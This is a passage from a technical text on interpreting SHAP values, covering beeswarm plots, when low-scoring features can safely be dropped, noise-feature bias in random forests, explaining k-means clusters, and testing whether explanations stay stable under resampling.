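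A simpler calculation treats the SHAP values of the explained rows as a sample. If the absolute values for floor area have a standard deviation of 20,000 over 400 rows, the standard error of their mean is 1,000. This measures only the uncertainty from the choice of rows. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* points out that such inference is conditional on the trained model, so it ignores uncertainty in the model itself. A forest fitted to a new sample could rank correlated features differently.

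### Reading a beeswarm plot

A beeswarm plot shows the individual SHAP values behind the averages. Each feature has a horizontal strip, and each case is a dot placed at its SHAP value for that feature. Dots with similar values pile up, so the strip is thicker where there are more cases. The shap package colours the dots from blue for low values of the feature to red for high ones. By default, it sorts the features by mean absolute SHAP value, with the largest at the top.

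For x1 in the four-cell tree, 80 percent of the dots are in one pile at +1.5, with three red dots for every blue one. There is also a small red pile at −3 and a small blue pile at −9. The plot shows that low values of x1 can make either a small positive or a large negative contribution, which none of the three averages reveals.

When the explained rows are also the background, each feature's SHAP values average zero. A thick pile of dots just to the right of zero therefore comes with a thinner tail that reaches further to the left, as it does here. A long tail on one side means that the feature has a large effect on a few predictions, not that it usually pushes predictions in that direction.

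The colours show how the contributions relate to the feature's value:

- Blue on the left and red on the right means that higher values of the feature tend to come with higher SHAP values.
- Blue and red together on one side, with intermediate colours on the other, suggests a U-shaped or hump-shaped response, such as that of comfort to indoor temperature.
- Blue and red mixed along the whole strip suggests an interaction or noise.

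The next step after a beeswarm plot is a dependence plot coloured by a second feature, because the beeswarm plot does not show which feature is responsible for an interaction. If that second feature is a category with arbitrary number codes, the order of the colours has no meaning.

A dot at zero means only that the feature got no credit in that row. *InstaSHAP* recommends using the variance of a feature's SHAP values over all rows to judge whether it matters globally. Because the signed mean is zero, this variance equals the average squared SHAP value. It gives more weight to rare, large contributions than mean absolute SHAP does.

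### Zero on all the data

Analysts often delete the features at the bottom of the ranking, but this is not always safe. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove that a feature can have a marginal SHAP value of exactly zero in every possible row of data and still affect the model's output on those rows.

Their example is a function on a ring-shaped cloud of points, but a small table is enough. Suppose only the four combinations in bold occur in the data, each equally often, and the model gives these outputs:

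| | x2 = 1 | x2 = 2 | x2 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | **−1** | 7 | −1 |
| x1 = 2 | **0** | **0** | 0 |
| x1 = 3 | 1 | −7 | **1** |

On the real rows, the output is always x1 − 2, and the average output is 0. Take the row where both features are 1. If only x1 is known, the marginal rule fills in x2 from the data, where it is 1 half the time and 2 or 3 a quarter of the time each. The average output is ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 7 + ¼ × (−1) = 1. If only x2 is known, x1 is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and the average output is 0. The SHAP value of x1 is therefore

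½ × [(1 − 0) + (−1 − 0)] = 0.

The same calculation gives x1 a SHAP value of zero on the other three real rows. All the credit goes to x2, although x1 alone determines the output on every real row. This happens because the calculation includes the outputs 7 and −7, which come from combinations that never occur. An analyst who deleted x1 could no longer tell the outputs −1 and 0 apart when x2 is 1.

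A random forest could not learn this table from the four real combinations, because its leaf values are averages of real outcomes, which lie between −1 and 1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used a linear program to choose the outputs for combinations outside the data. The example is weak evidence that SHAP scores would completely miss an important feature in an ordinary forest, but it does prove that a low score alone does not guarantee that a feature is safe to delete.

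Their first theorem states when a feature can be safely deleted. It covers all combinations of the values that the features take separately, which here means all nine cells. A model ignores a feature on these combinations if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero on every one of them. In the example, x1 has a SHAP value of +4 where x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and −4 where x1 = 3 and x2 = 2, so it does not meet this condition.

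The analyst can remedy this by shuffling every column of the data table independently, then using the shuffled table as both the cases and the background. In the example, each of the two revealing cells makes up about one sixteenth of a large shuffled table, so the mean absolute SHAP value of x1 rises from 0 to 0.5.

A second theorem covers scores that are small but not zero. For a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, suppose that a feature's mean absolute SHAP on the shuffled distribution is at most ε. Then some function g that does not use the feature satisfies

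average of (f − g)² < d² × ε,

where the average is also over the shuffled distribution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar bound, with an extra error term, for KernelSHAP, a sampling method that approximates SHAP values for any type of model.

The bound is too loose to be of much use with many features. With 30 features, guaranteeing an average squared difference below 0.01 requires a score of at most 0.01/900, or about 0.000011. For a forest whose price predictions span a million, that is a mean absolute SHAP of 11, and the typical difference could still be almost 100,000. The guarantee also applies to shuffled rows, many of which are impossible, so the difference on real rows could be larger. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say there are better ways to select features. The most direct is to refit the forest without the feature and compare the errors on held-out rows.

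### Noise features and training rows

The opposite error, a high score for a feature unrelated to the outcome, is more common in random forests. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, shows this with data on Titanic passengers. The forest predicted survival from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID, an arbitrary number. For one passenger, the ID had the second-largest SHAP value and ticket class had the smallest. Scrambling the IDs barely changed the spread of their SHAP values, which confirms that the IDs carried no information about survival.

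A feature with many distinct values gives a tree many places to split. A yes-or-no column allows one split, while an ID that differs for each of 700 passengers allows 699. Some of those splits will separate survivors from victims by chance, particularly in small nodes deep in the tree. When the analyst explains a training row, the value of its leaf partly reflects that row's own outcome, so chance splits look like real effects. The errors of individual trees partly cancel out in the forest's predictions. Mean absolute SHAP ignores the signs of the errors that remain, so they add to the feature's score instead of cancelling across rows.

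Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, analysed the same problem in an older score, which adds up how much the cuts on each feature reduce the variance of the outcome. They proved that, under certain conditions, the expected total for all noise features is at most a constant times

depth × log(number of rows × number of features) / minimum leaf size.

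Deep trees with small leaves, the usual choice in random forests, are therefore the most exposed.

Li and colleagues also tested SHAP scores on simulated data with 50 features, five of them relevant. The features had between 2 and 51 distinct values, and the relevant ones were all among the ten with the fewest. For regression forests with a minimum leaf size of 1, a randomly chosen relevant feature outscored a randomly chosen noise feature only 33 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. With a minimum leaf size of 100, the figure rose to 46 percent. The test was hard because the variance of the noise in the outcome was 100 times that of the signal. On real genomic measurements with simulated outcomes and equally strong noise, the figures were 96 and 97 percent, probably because these features were all numeric measurements and differed less in how many cuts they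 allowed.

One remedy is to compute each tree's SHAP values only on its out-of-bag rows, which did not influence the tree because they were left out of its bootstrap sample. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, found that this was not enough on the Titanic data, where passenger ID kept a sizeable score. The trees still split on the ID, so its SHAP values on out-of-bag rows are random but not zero.

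Loecher then multiplied each out-of-bag SHAP value by the passenger's actual outcome before averaging, and the score for passenger ID disappeared. Since signed SHAP values average roughly zero, the average product measures how closely they follow the outcomes, and the SHAP values of a noise feature do not follow the outcomes on unseen rows.

The method in the 2023 paper shrinks the SHAP values instead. The analyst splits the data in two, fits a forest to each half, and uses both forests to explain the same half, which only one of them was trained on. For each feature, a linear regression then uses the values from the forest trained on that half to predict the values from the other forest. The analyst multiplies the original values by the slope of this regression. In a simulation with one relevant feature and four noise features, the two sets of values had an R² of 0.91 for the relevant feature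 and at most 0.05 for the noise features, whose scores therefore shrank towards zero.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, calculate how far a few additional training rows with unknown outcomes could shift each SHAP value, without refitting the model or splitting the data. In a leaf where four of five rows belong to the target class, the predicted probability is 0.80, but two more rows could move it to between 0.57 and 0.86. In a leaf with 40 of 50 rows in the class, two more rows could move it only to between 0.77 and 0.81. Each SHAP value becomes an interval. The "pessimistic" score averages the smallest absolute value in each interval, which lowers the scores most for features whose SHAP values come from small leaves.

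Both papers used the same 50-feature design, this time for classification. The table shows how often a relevant feature outscored a noise feature:

| Score | 2023 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 66% | 82% |
| Out-of-bag rows only | 73% | 85% |
| Shrunk | 89% | 79% |
| Pessimistic | not tested | 83% |
| Breiman's shuffling test | 65% | not tested |

The shrunk score was the best in the first experiment and the worst in the second. The pessimistic score improved on plain SHAP by only one percentage point, in an experiment with five repetitions, so there is little reason to use it for this purpose. Zhu and colleagues computed the plain score on test rows, which probably explains part of its better result in their experiment. Only the advantage of out-of-bag rows over plain SHAP appears in both columns. For a regression forest, the simplest precaution is therefore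 to compute mean absolute SHAP on out-of-bag or held-out rows. The interval method, as published, is for class probabilities.

Whether the noise features' scores are wrong depends on what the analyst wants to explain. Loecher points out that they are biased as a guide to the real world but correct as a description of the forest, which does use passenger ID. An analyst looking for the causes of survival should therefore correct the scores. If the goal is to audit the forest, the analyst should leave them as they are, because they reveal a defect, and then refit the model without the ID column or with larger leaves.

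## Explaining k-means clusters with SHAP values

SHAP values split a number among the features, but k-means returns only a label such as "cluster 3". The 3 is arbitrary, because another run could label the same customers 1. There is also no target column, so an assignment cannot be right or wrong in the way a predicted price can. To compute SHAP values for cluster membership, an analyst must first choose a numerical function to represent it. A common choice is to train a classifier on the cluster labels and explain its output. The alternative is to explain the distances to the centroids, which k-means itself uses to assign clusters.

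### Training a classifier on the labels

A surrogate classifier is a supervised model that learns to reproduce the cluster labels. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Put the features on comparable scales, usually z-scores, and save the means and standard deviations.
2. Run k-means from many starting points, keep the solution with the lowest squared error, and save its centroids and labels.
3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the same scaled features.
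4. Compare its predictions with the k-means labels on held-out rows. The closeness of the match is the surrogate's fidelity.
5. Compute SHAP values for each cluster separately. With 25 features and four clusters, every row gets 100 values.
6. Read the values next to the centroids, converted back to the original units.

Random forests and boosted trees are convenient surrogates because TreeSHAP explains them quickly.

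In *An Explainable Unsupervised-to-Supervised Machine Learning Framework for Dietary Pattern Discovery*, Yu and Chiu (2026) followed this procedure with 2,146 adults from the UK's national diet survey. They described each person's diet by 25 features, such as fibre and free sugars per 1,000 kilocalories, and settled on four clusters of 449 to 616 people. Diets in one cluster were high in fat, meat and sodium, those in another in fibre, fruit and vegetables, those in a third in sugary snacks and drinks, and those in the fourth in dairy and cereals. A logistic regression predicted the cluster labels of held-out participants with an F1 score of 0.963, where 1 is a perfect match. XGBoost scored 0.920 and a random forest 0.887.

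The SHAP values of the logistic regression show why the last step matters. They ranked total sugars first among the drivers of the fat-and-meat cluster. A dietitian who saw only this ranking might conclude that people in the cluster eat a lot of sugar, but the centroids show that they eat less than the others.

In *Interpretable Clustering for Patient Phenotyping using Advanced Machine Learning Models* (2024), Zawadzki and Parvaneh used k-means to group 581 patients who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter into six clusters, based on 17 measurements. Of seven surrogate models for predicting a patient's cluster, a boosted-tree model had the highest F1 score (0.879) and a single decision tree had the lowest (0.662). In one cluster of 25 patients, 75 percent had heart muscle injury during the operation, compared with 20 to 35 percent in the other clusters. By SHAP value, the main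 predictor of membership in this cluster was creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, at levels above roughly 4 milligrams per decilitre.

A table of cluster means shows most of this. Creatinine averages 5.5 in that cluster and between 1.2 and 1.5 in the other five. The SHAP values add an approximate threshold and can explain individual patients, which a table of means cannot. However, Zawadzki and Parvaneh refitted the final model to all 581 patients before explaining it, so the values may partly reflect chance splits, particularly for a cluster of 25 patients.

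### Why the surrogate scores so well

High fidelity is expected because the labels are an exact and simple function of the features the classifier receives. The boundary between two k-means clusters is always flat, since it consists of the points equally far from both centroids. Logistic regression also draws flat boundaries, so with enough data it can reproduce the labels of any k-means solution almost perfectly. Yu and Chiu took its success as a sign that linear combinations of dietary features separate their clusters, but this kind of separation exists between k-means clusters in any dataset.

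Tree models are at a disadvantage here because each test uses one feature, so they can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. Zawadzki and Parvaneh justified their more advanced models by the complex, non-linear relationships that a single tree may miss. For k-means, the better model is still only an approximation to a rule that the analyst already has. (Some methods instead define the clusters by a short tree of readable rules.)

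A surrogate can predict cluster labels perfectly even when the data contain no groups. Suppose the data are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. With k = 2, k-means puts the centroids at 0.25 and 0.75 and the boundary at 0.5. A tree with the single test "below 0.5" reproduces every label, including those of held-out rows. SHAP values would correctly show that this feature determines membership, and a significance test would show an enormous difference between the two groups. *Cluster LOCO* (He and Allen, 2026) calls this kind of test double dipping, because it uses the same data to define the groups and to check how they differ.

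Yu and Chiu discuss the circularity and don't claim that the classifier predicts health, but they go too far in interpreting its score as evidence that the clusters are reproducible. The held-out participants had already helped to determine the centroids, so the score shows only that the classifier learned the assignment rule. The silhouette score is more informative about the clusters. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when rows are much closer to their own cluster than to the next one, and here it was only 0.07.

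He and Allen describe a harder test, built on earlier work on cluster validation, of whether the same clusters appear in new data. The analyst splits the rows in half and clusters each half separately. A classifier trained on the labels of one half then predicts labels for the other, and the analyst compares these with the labels that k-means found there. Failing this test is a good reason to distrust the clusters. But the evenly spread line would pass it, since k-means would cut both halves near 0.5, so passing does not prove that there are gaps between the clusters.

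A surrogate with high fidelity may still use the features differently from k-means. *A Deep Variational Approach to Clustering Survival Data*, a 2021 paper that applied TreeSHAP to a surrogate classifier, notes that the classifier selects the dimensions that best separate the clusters. If a table contains the same column twice, k-means counts it twice in every distance. A tree can reproduce the labels from one copy and ignore the other, and the marginal rule then gives the ignored copy a SHAP value of zero.

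Different surrogates can also give different explanations. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) compared the SHAP rankings of several models trained to imitate Schelling's simulation of residential segregation. The rankings fell into two groups, and the paper concludes that in most cases the explanations described the surrogate rather than the simulation. The study did not involve clustering, but the same problem applies there. The result also casts doubt on Zawadzki and Parvaneh's claim that SHAP makes cluster interpretation consistent across models.

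An analyst who still prefers a surrogate can test it more thoroughly for k-means than for most systems. Marginal SHAP values depend on the surrogate's output for hybrid rows, which the usual held-out test does not cover. K-means can label any row, real or not, so the analyst can create hybrid rows, assign each to its nearest centroid and measure the surrogate's fidelity on them too.

Some clustering algorithms have no rule for assigning new rows to clusters, so a surrogate may be unavoidable. In *GALACTIC*, Fragkathoulas, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2026) train one for this reason but claim it is accurate only near the observed data. Hybrid rows can lie far from those data.

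### Explaining the distances directly

For two centroids a and b, define the margin of a row x as

margin = (squared distance from x to b) − (squared distance from x to a).

The row belongs to a if the margin is positive. A squared distance is a sum over features, so the margin is also a sum over features, and the term for feature j is

(xⱼ − bⱼ)² − (xⱼ − aⱼ)² = 2(aⱼ − bⱼ)xⱼ + bⱼ² − aⱼ².

The squares of xⱼ cancel, which makes the margin linear in the features. As in any linear model, the marginal SHAP value is the slope times the difference between the feature's value and its background mean mⱼ:

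φⱼ = 2(aⱼ − bⱼ)(xⱼ − mⱼ).

This is exact and needs neither a surrogate nor a special algorithm.

Suppose the centroids are a = (1, 0.5) and b = (−1, −0.5), and the row to explain is (0.5, −0.8). Its squared distance is 1.94 to a and 2.34 to b, so it belongs to a with a margin of 0.4. If b is the only background row, the base value is −5 and the SHAP values are

- feature 1: 2 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 1) = +6
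- feature 2: 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (−0.8 + 0.5) = −0.6

The SHAP values add up to 5.4, the difference between −5 and 0.4. Feature 1 moves the row strongly towards a, while feature 2 moves it slightly towards b.

The result is different if the analyst explains the hard label, which is 1 for cluster a and 0 for cluster b:

| Known features | Row used | Margin | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −0.5) | −5.0 | 0 |
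| Feature 1 only | (0.5, −0.5) | +1.0 | 1 |
| Feature 2 only | (−1, −0.8) | −5.6 | 0 |
| Both | (0.5, −0.8) | +0.4 | 1 |

Feature 1 now gets a SHAP value of 1 and feature 2 gets 0, because adding feature 2 never changes the label. The hard label hides that feature 2 counts against membership. It also hides how close the decision was, since a row with a margin of 40 would get the same label.

The choice of background matters here as much as it does for a forest. If the background is the whole dataset and the two clusters are equally large, both feature means and the base value are 0. The SHAP values become +2 for feature 1 and −1.6 for feature 2. Feature 2 therefore almost cancels feature 1 when the background is the average row, although it looked negligible in the comparison with centroid b.

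A row's SHAP values can be compared with the averages for its cluster. The mean of the rows in cluster a is its centroid, so with the same background their average SHAP values are 2 × 2 × 1 = +4 for feature 1 and 2 × 1 × 0.5 = +1 for feature 2. A typical member is therefore in cluster a because of both features, whereas the row in the example is there despite its second feature.

SHAP values add less to a summary of the whole clustering. For each feature, the formula multiplies the difference between the centroids by the row's distance from the mean, and z-scored features all have the same standard deviation. With two clusters, ranking features by mean absolute SHAP value therefore usually gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the difference between the centroids, which the analyst can read from a table.

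The margin also makes it easy to find what would move a row to another cluster. In the example, the margin equals 4x₁ + 2x₂, so lowering feature 1 by just over 0.1, or feature 2 by just over 0.2, would put the row in cluster b. Fragkathoulas and colleagues recommend such explanations, called counterfactuals, for clusters of time series. A reader couldn't tell from a SHAP value of +6 that such a small change in feature 1 would be enough.

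### Three or more clusters

With more clusters, a row has to be closer to its own centroid than to every other one. Add a third centroid, c = (1, −2.5), to the example. The row (0.5, −0.8) still belongs to a, and each margin splits into one term per feature:

| | a compared with b | a compared with c |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| Feature 2 | −1.6 | +1.2 |
| Margin | +0.4 | +1.2 |

These terms are also the SHAP values if the background mean lies halfway between the two centroids being compared. Feature 2 counts against a in the comparison with b but in favour of a in the comparison with c, so whether it supports membership of a depends on the comparison cluster. The comparison with the second-nearest cluster, here b, is often the most informative because the row came closest to joining that cluster instead.

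If each cluster needs a single score, the natural choice is its smallest margin, which is positive only when the row belongs to the cluster. This minimum is not a sum over features, because changing one feature can change which rival cluster is nearest. The closed form therefore no longer applies, and the analyst has to compute the Shapley values over coalitions of features or estimate them by sampling.

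Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, use a smooth version of this minimum. They turn the squared distances into membership probabilities,

P(cluster k) = exp(−β × squared distance to k) / (sum of the same expression over all clusters),

and prove that the log-odds of membership are a soft minimum of the margins, multiplied by β. With β = 1, the row in the example belongs to a with a probability of only 0.51. As β grows, the probabilities approach hard labels. The analyst has to choose β, and Kauffmann and colleagues set it so that the highest membership probability had a chosen average, 0.8 for ordinary k-means.

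The quantity explained is the log-odds of cluster membership rather than the probability, because the probability cannot rise above 1. Two rows may both have a probability of at least 0.99 even though one is much deeper inside the cluster, and the log-odds preserve that difference. The same argument applies to a surrogate classifier, whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1 for most rows if it fits the labels well.

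Their method rewrites k-means as a small neural network and passes the log-odds back to the features with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining neural networks, rather than computing Shapley values. Most of the log-odds passes through the comparison with the nearest competing cluster. In the example, with β = 1, 69 percent would pass through the comparison with b and 31 percent through the comparison with c.

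In a test on handwritten digits, with one cluster per digit, an image of a 3 was in its cluster partly because two areas on its left were empty. Filling them in would turn the 3 into an 8. Kauffmann and colleagues then replaced pixels in order of relevance, starting with the most relevant, and measured how quickly the evidence for membership fell. Their method did better than two simple gradient methods but worse than two slower ones, which had the advantage of using the same reference images as the test.

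*Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500* (2022) applies the technique to k-means clusters of stock-market data. It points out that each network tests one cluster against all the others, so a full explanation needs as many networks as clusters. If a row does not belong to the cluster being tested, the network does not show which cluster the row belongs to.

### Reading the signs

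When the explained function is a margin, a log-odds or a probability of membership, a positive SHAP value means that the feature moves the case towards the cluster, relative to the background, and a negative value means that it moves the case away. The sign does not show whether the feature's value is high or low. In the diet study, for example, low sugar intake can have a positive SHAP value for the fat-and-meat cluster.

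For class probabilities, each feature's SHAP values sum to zero across the clusters. The probabilities add up to 1 whichever features are known, so a feature that raises one must lower others by the same total. For one person, sugary drinks might contribute +0.30 to the snack cluster, −0.20 to the fruit-and-vegetable cluster, −0.10 to the dairy cluster and 0 to the fat-and-meat cluster. The −0.10 may simply offset the snack cluster's higher probability, without any special link between sugary drinks and dairy. The rule does not generally hold for log-odds or for separate classifiers that each test one cluster against the rest.

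The signs reverse if the explained function is a distance. The anonymous manuscript *SHAP-C* explains how far a row lies from its own centroid, with the average distance within the cluster as the base value. A positive SHAP value therefore means that a feature makes the row less typical of its cluster. Yet *SHAP-C* interprets a large positive value for one industrial record as a strong contribution to its membership, which is backwards unless the plots reverse the sign somewhere.

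The distance to one centroid also leaves out the rivals, so it explains how typical a row is rather than why it belongs to this cluster and not another. Using the squared distance and the cluster's own rows as background, the SHAP value of feature j would be

(xⱼ − cⱼ)² − variance of feature j within the cluster,

where c is the centroid. Features that vary a lot inside the cluster therefore tend to get large values, even if they do not separate it from the others. This may explain a surprise in *SHAP-C*'s test on 210 wheat kernels of three varieties. The asymmetry of the kernel came first in all three clusters, ahead of the length and width measurements that earlier research had led its authors to expect.

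### Importance scores without SHAP

An analyst who only wants to rank features can apply a version of Breiman's shuffling test to the clusters. In *Algorithm-Agnostic Interpretations for Clustering* (2022), Scholbeck, Funk and Casalicchio shuffle one feature, assign the altered rows to the existing clusters and measure how much the assignments change. The method requires no surrogate and works for any algorithm that can assign new rows to clusters.

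The result depends on how the changes are counted. In a simulation with one cluster of 60 rows and three of 20 rows each, the share of rows that kept their cluster was 0.58 for both features. A score that gave each cluster equal weight was 0.43 for the first feature and 0.64 for the second, so the first was more important for most clusters. The overall share did not show this because half the rows were in the large cluster.

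Scores for individual clusters can reveal even more. In another simulation, Scholbeck and colleagues found these similarities between the assignments before and after shuffling, where a low number means an important feature:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | All clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Feature 2 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.66 |

The two features look equally important overall, although cluster 1 depends only on the first and cluster 3 mainly on the second. The same can happen with mean absolute SHAP, so it is worth reporting for each cluster separately.

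Like the SHAP values, these scores keep the centroids fixed. They show what would happen to a row with different values, not which clusters would form if the analyst removed a feature and ran the algorithm again. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, the features that scored as important also mattered when the algorithm was run again. Clusters found with all the features matched the diagnosis in 92 percent of cases. Clustering again with only the four most important features gave 89 percent, and using only the four least important gave 52 percent.

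The importance score of He and Allen builds on the test with two separately clustered halves. They retrain the classifier without one feature and record how much worse it predicts the labels of the other half. They compared this score with existing ones on interlaced half-circles, a shape k-means cannot separate, and added two columns of noise. K-means recovered the true groups poorly, and the scores based on it, including one that uses Shapley values, were high for the noise columns. Their own score ranked all the features correctly when combined with an algorithm that did find the groups.

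The comparison is better evidence about k-means than about Shapley values. If k-means used the noise columns to form its clusters, an explanation that credits them is accurate and the clustering is at fault. On simpler data with round or elliptical clusters, two methods designed for k-means reliably found the relevant features. The Shapley-based score did badly on that data as the number of features grew, which He and Allen attribute to the small number of samples used to approximate it. Their own split-half score is weak when two features are strongly correlated. Both can score low, because the classifier can still use one after losing the other.

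All these methods give each feature a separate score, which can miss what characterises a cluster. Connor, Jurek-Loughrey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feature Importance*, built 120 artificial datasets, each representing one cluster, with 500 rows and 10 to 100 features. They inserted a known pattern into two to four features, such as jointly high values, a correlation, or a switch in which half the rows were high and half were low. They tested a random-forest surrogate with shuffling importance, the local explanation method LIME, and principal component analysis.

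Depending on the pattern, the forest put between 88 and 100 percent of the relevant features at the top of its ranking. But the gap between relevant and irrelevant features was often tiny, and no method reliably showed how the relevant ones were related. For example, a doctor would learn that two blood values matter, but not that they rise and fall together. Connor and colleagues did not test SHAP, but ordinary SHAP values also give one number per feature, so the same limitation probably applies. Plotting the top features against each other within the cluster is a simple way to look for such relationships.

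### Clustering the SHAP values instead

Some studies reverse the order by training a supervised model on a real target, computing its SHAP values and then clustering those values. Lundberg and colleagues called this supervised clustering and used it to group 2,000 people in census data by how each feature contributed to the model's prediction of a high or low income. Supervised clustering avoids the problem of mixed units because every SHAP value is in the unit of the model's output. A feature the model doesn't use gets a marginal SHAP value of zero and has no effect on the groups.

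In *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, Lin and Fukuyama (2025) simulated 1,500 rows with ten features and three classes. Rows mostly belonged to the third class when the first feature was positive and the second negative, or the reverse. A two-dimensional map of the raw data showed no groups, but the SHAP values of a boosted-tree model formed four groups, one for each of the first two classes and one for each sign combination in the third. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) also found two subgroups within one class of simulated data, and they appeared in the SHAP values of all three classifiers it compared.

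In *Clusters in Explanation Space* (2019), Schulz, Verma and colleagues tested whether clustering SHAP values could recover known subtypes. In four datasets, they merged several classes into one, trained a random forest to separate the merged class from the rest and clustered the SHAP values. They scored the match with the original classes by adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. On cancer data, the score rose from 0.10 with the raw features to 0.68 with the SHAP values. On brain scans grouped by age, it rose only from 0.04 to 0.15.

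These results do not mean that SHAP improves k-means in general, because the groups depend on the target and on the quality of the model. The method groups cases by how their features contribute to the model's prediction. A retailer with no outcome to predict cannot use it, and one that predicts spending may get different groups from one that predicts returns. The SHAP values of a surrogate classifier, by contrast, explain clusters that already exist.

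### When the labels change, so do the explanations

The SHAP values of a cluster describe one run of k-means on one version of the data. Yu and Chiu measured how much their four clusters changed under other choices, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement:

| Change | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Different random starts | 0.948 |
| Total energy intake added as a feature | 0.921 |
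| Extreme values left uncapped | 0.768 |
| Participants resampled | 0.676 |
| Nutrients only | 0.438 |
| Food groups only | 0.244 |

The random start had little effect on the clusters here, but the choice of features had a large effect. A participant might move from the dairy cluster to the snack cluster because an analyst dropped the food groups, and the SHAP values would explain either assignment equally well. The surrogate's F1 score of 0.963 does not reflect this sensitivity, since it measures only how well the classifier reproduces one of these groupings.

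Scaling a feature can change both the cluster labels and the credit each feature receives. Multiplying a feature by s multiplies its term in the margin by s². In the two-cluster example, the terms of the row (0.5, −0.8) are +2 and −1.6. Stretching the second feature by 12 percent changes its term to about −2.007, which moves the row to cluster b even if the centroids change only by the same stretch. An explanation of Wongoutong's unscaled penguin clusters would give nearly all the credit to body weight.

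The number of clusters can affect a row's explanation even when the row stays grouped with the same rows, because it changes which other clusters the row's own cluster is compared with. In the example, adding centroid c left the row in cluster a but introduced a comparison in which feature 2 supports membership. When Yu and Chiu resampled participants, they found three clusters more stable than four, with an index of 0.786 compared with 0.676. They still chose four because the patterns were more useful to dietitians. That is a legitimate reason, but it makes the explanations depend partly on a judgement about usefulness.

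An analyst can check how much the explanations vary by repeating the whole procedure with different starts, resampled rows and reasonable alternative scalings. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so the analyst first needs to match clusters across runs, for example by pairing those that share the most rows. Otherwise, the analyst might average the SHAP values of the snack cluster in one run with those of the dairy cluster in the next. With the closed form for the distance margin, recomputing the SHAP values takes almost no time, so most of the time is spent rerunning k-means.

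## Testing the explanation before reporting it

SHAP values can change when the analyst draws another background sample or retrains the forest, even if they add up exactly to the prediction. Five tests measure how much they change. The first takes the least computation because it needs no retraining. The same tests work for a surrogate classifier if the analyst matches the cluster labels between runs.

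### Drawing another background sample

The analyst keeps the forest fixed, draws five random sets of 100 background rows and explains the same case with each set. If a feature's SHAP value changes sign between runs, or different features make up the top three, the background is too small to support the explanation.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues ran a large version of this test in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They trained five types of model, including decision trees, random forests and neural networks, on two loan datasets (German Credit and Give Me Some Credit), a medical one (Diabetes) and one from the US census (ACS Income). To separate two sources of variation, they first kept each trained model fixed and explained every test case five times with different seeds for the explanation method. They then fixed the explanation seed and retrained the models with different seeds. Retraining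 generally changed the explanations more than the explanation method's randomness did on the small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, while that randomness changed them more on the two larger datasets.

How unstable the explanations looked depended on the measure. The straight-line distance between the SHAP values of two runs almost never exceeded a benchmark derived from random explanations, but the top three features often changed. With 100 random background rows, at least one of the three differed in up to 28 percent of comparisons on German Credit, 30 percent on Diabetes, 24 percent on ACS Income and 49 percent on Give Me Some Credit. These figures all came from FT-Transformer, a neural network that had the highest share on every dataset, so the shares for random forests were no higher.

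Small changes can reorder features whose SHAP values are close. If location gets +5,200 and age +5,000, a shift of 300 can reverse their order, even though 300 is negligible next to floor area's 45,000. Readers usually look at the top of the list, so the analyst should check the features' ranks as well as their SHAP values.

A confident prediction can also have an unstable explanation. FT-Transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk, and five explanations of that prediction produced these results:

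| Feature | Median SHAP value | Range | Ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings status | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account status | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

For this applicant, no feature reached the top three in at least four runs. This is an extreme case, since the median applicant had three features that did. A single run would not have revealed this difference.

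These figures come from KernelSHAP, which samples both coalitions and background rows. Exact interventional TreeSHAP removes the randomness from sampling coalitions, and using every training row as background removes the rest. In the study, Diabetes has eight features, so KernelSHAP could use all 256 possible coalitions, and the disagreement practically vanished when all 313 training rows served as background. On German Credit, KernelSHAP could sample only some of the coalitions, and the top three features still changed in roughly 9 to 13 percent of comparisons for two neural networks, even with all 790 training rows as background.

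Two TreeSHAP runs on the same forest with the same background rows give the same values. Fixing the seed used to sample those rows makes the result repeatable, but a different sample of 100 rows might still give a different top three features. A larger background reduces this dependence on the sample. For FT-Transformer on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the share of comparisons with a different top three fell from 49 percent with 100 background rows to 19 percent with 1,600.

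If the test fails, the analyst can average the five runs, which is equivalent to using all 500 background rows, and add more batches until the signs and leading features stop changing. If two features still swap places, the analyst should report them as tied. Switching to conditional SHAP values does not remove this instability, because estimating them usually involves simulation. On the Diabetes data, repeated conditional estimates for two neural networks agreed on the top three features in 84 percent of comparisons, against 77 percent for marginal KernelSHAP.

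### Retraining with new seeds

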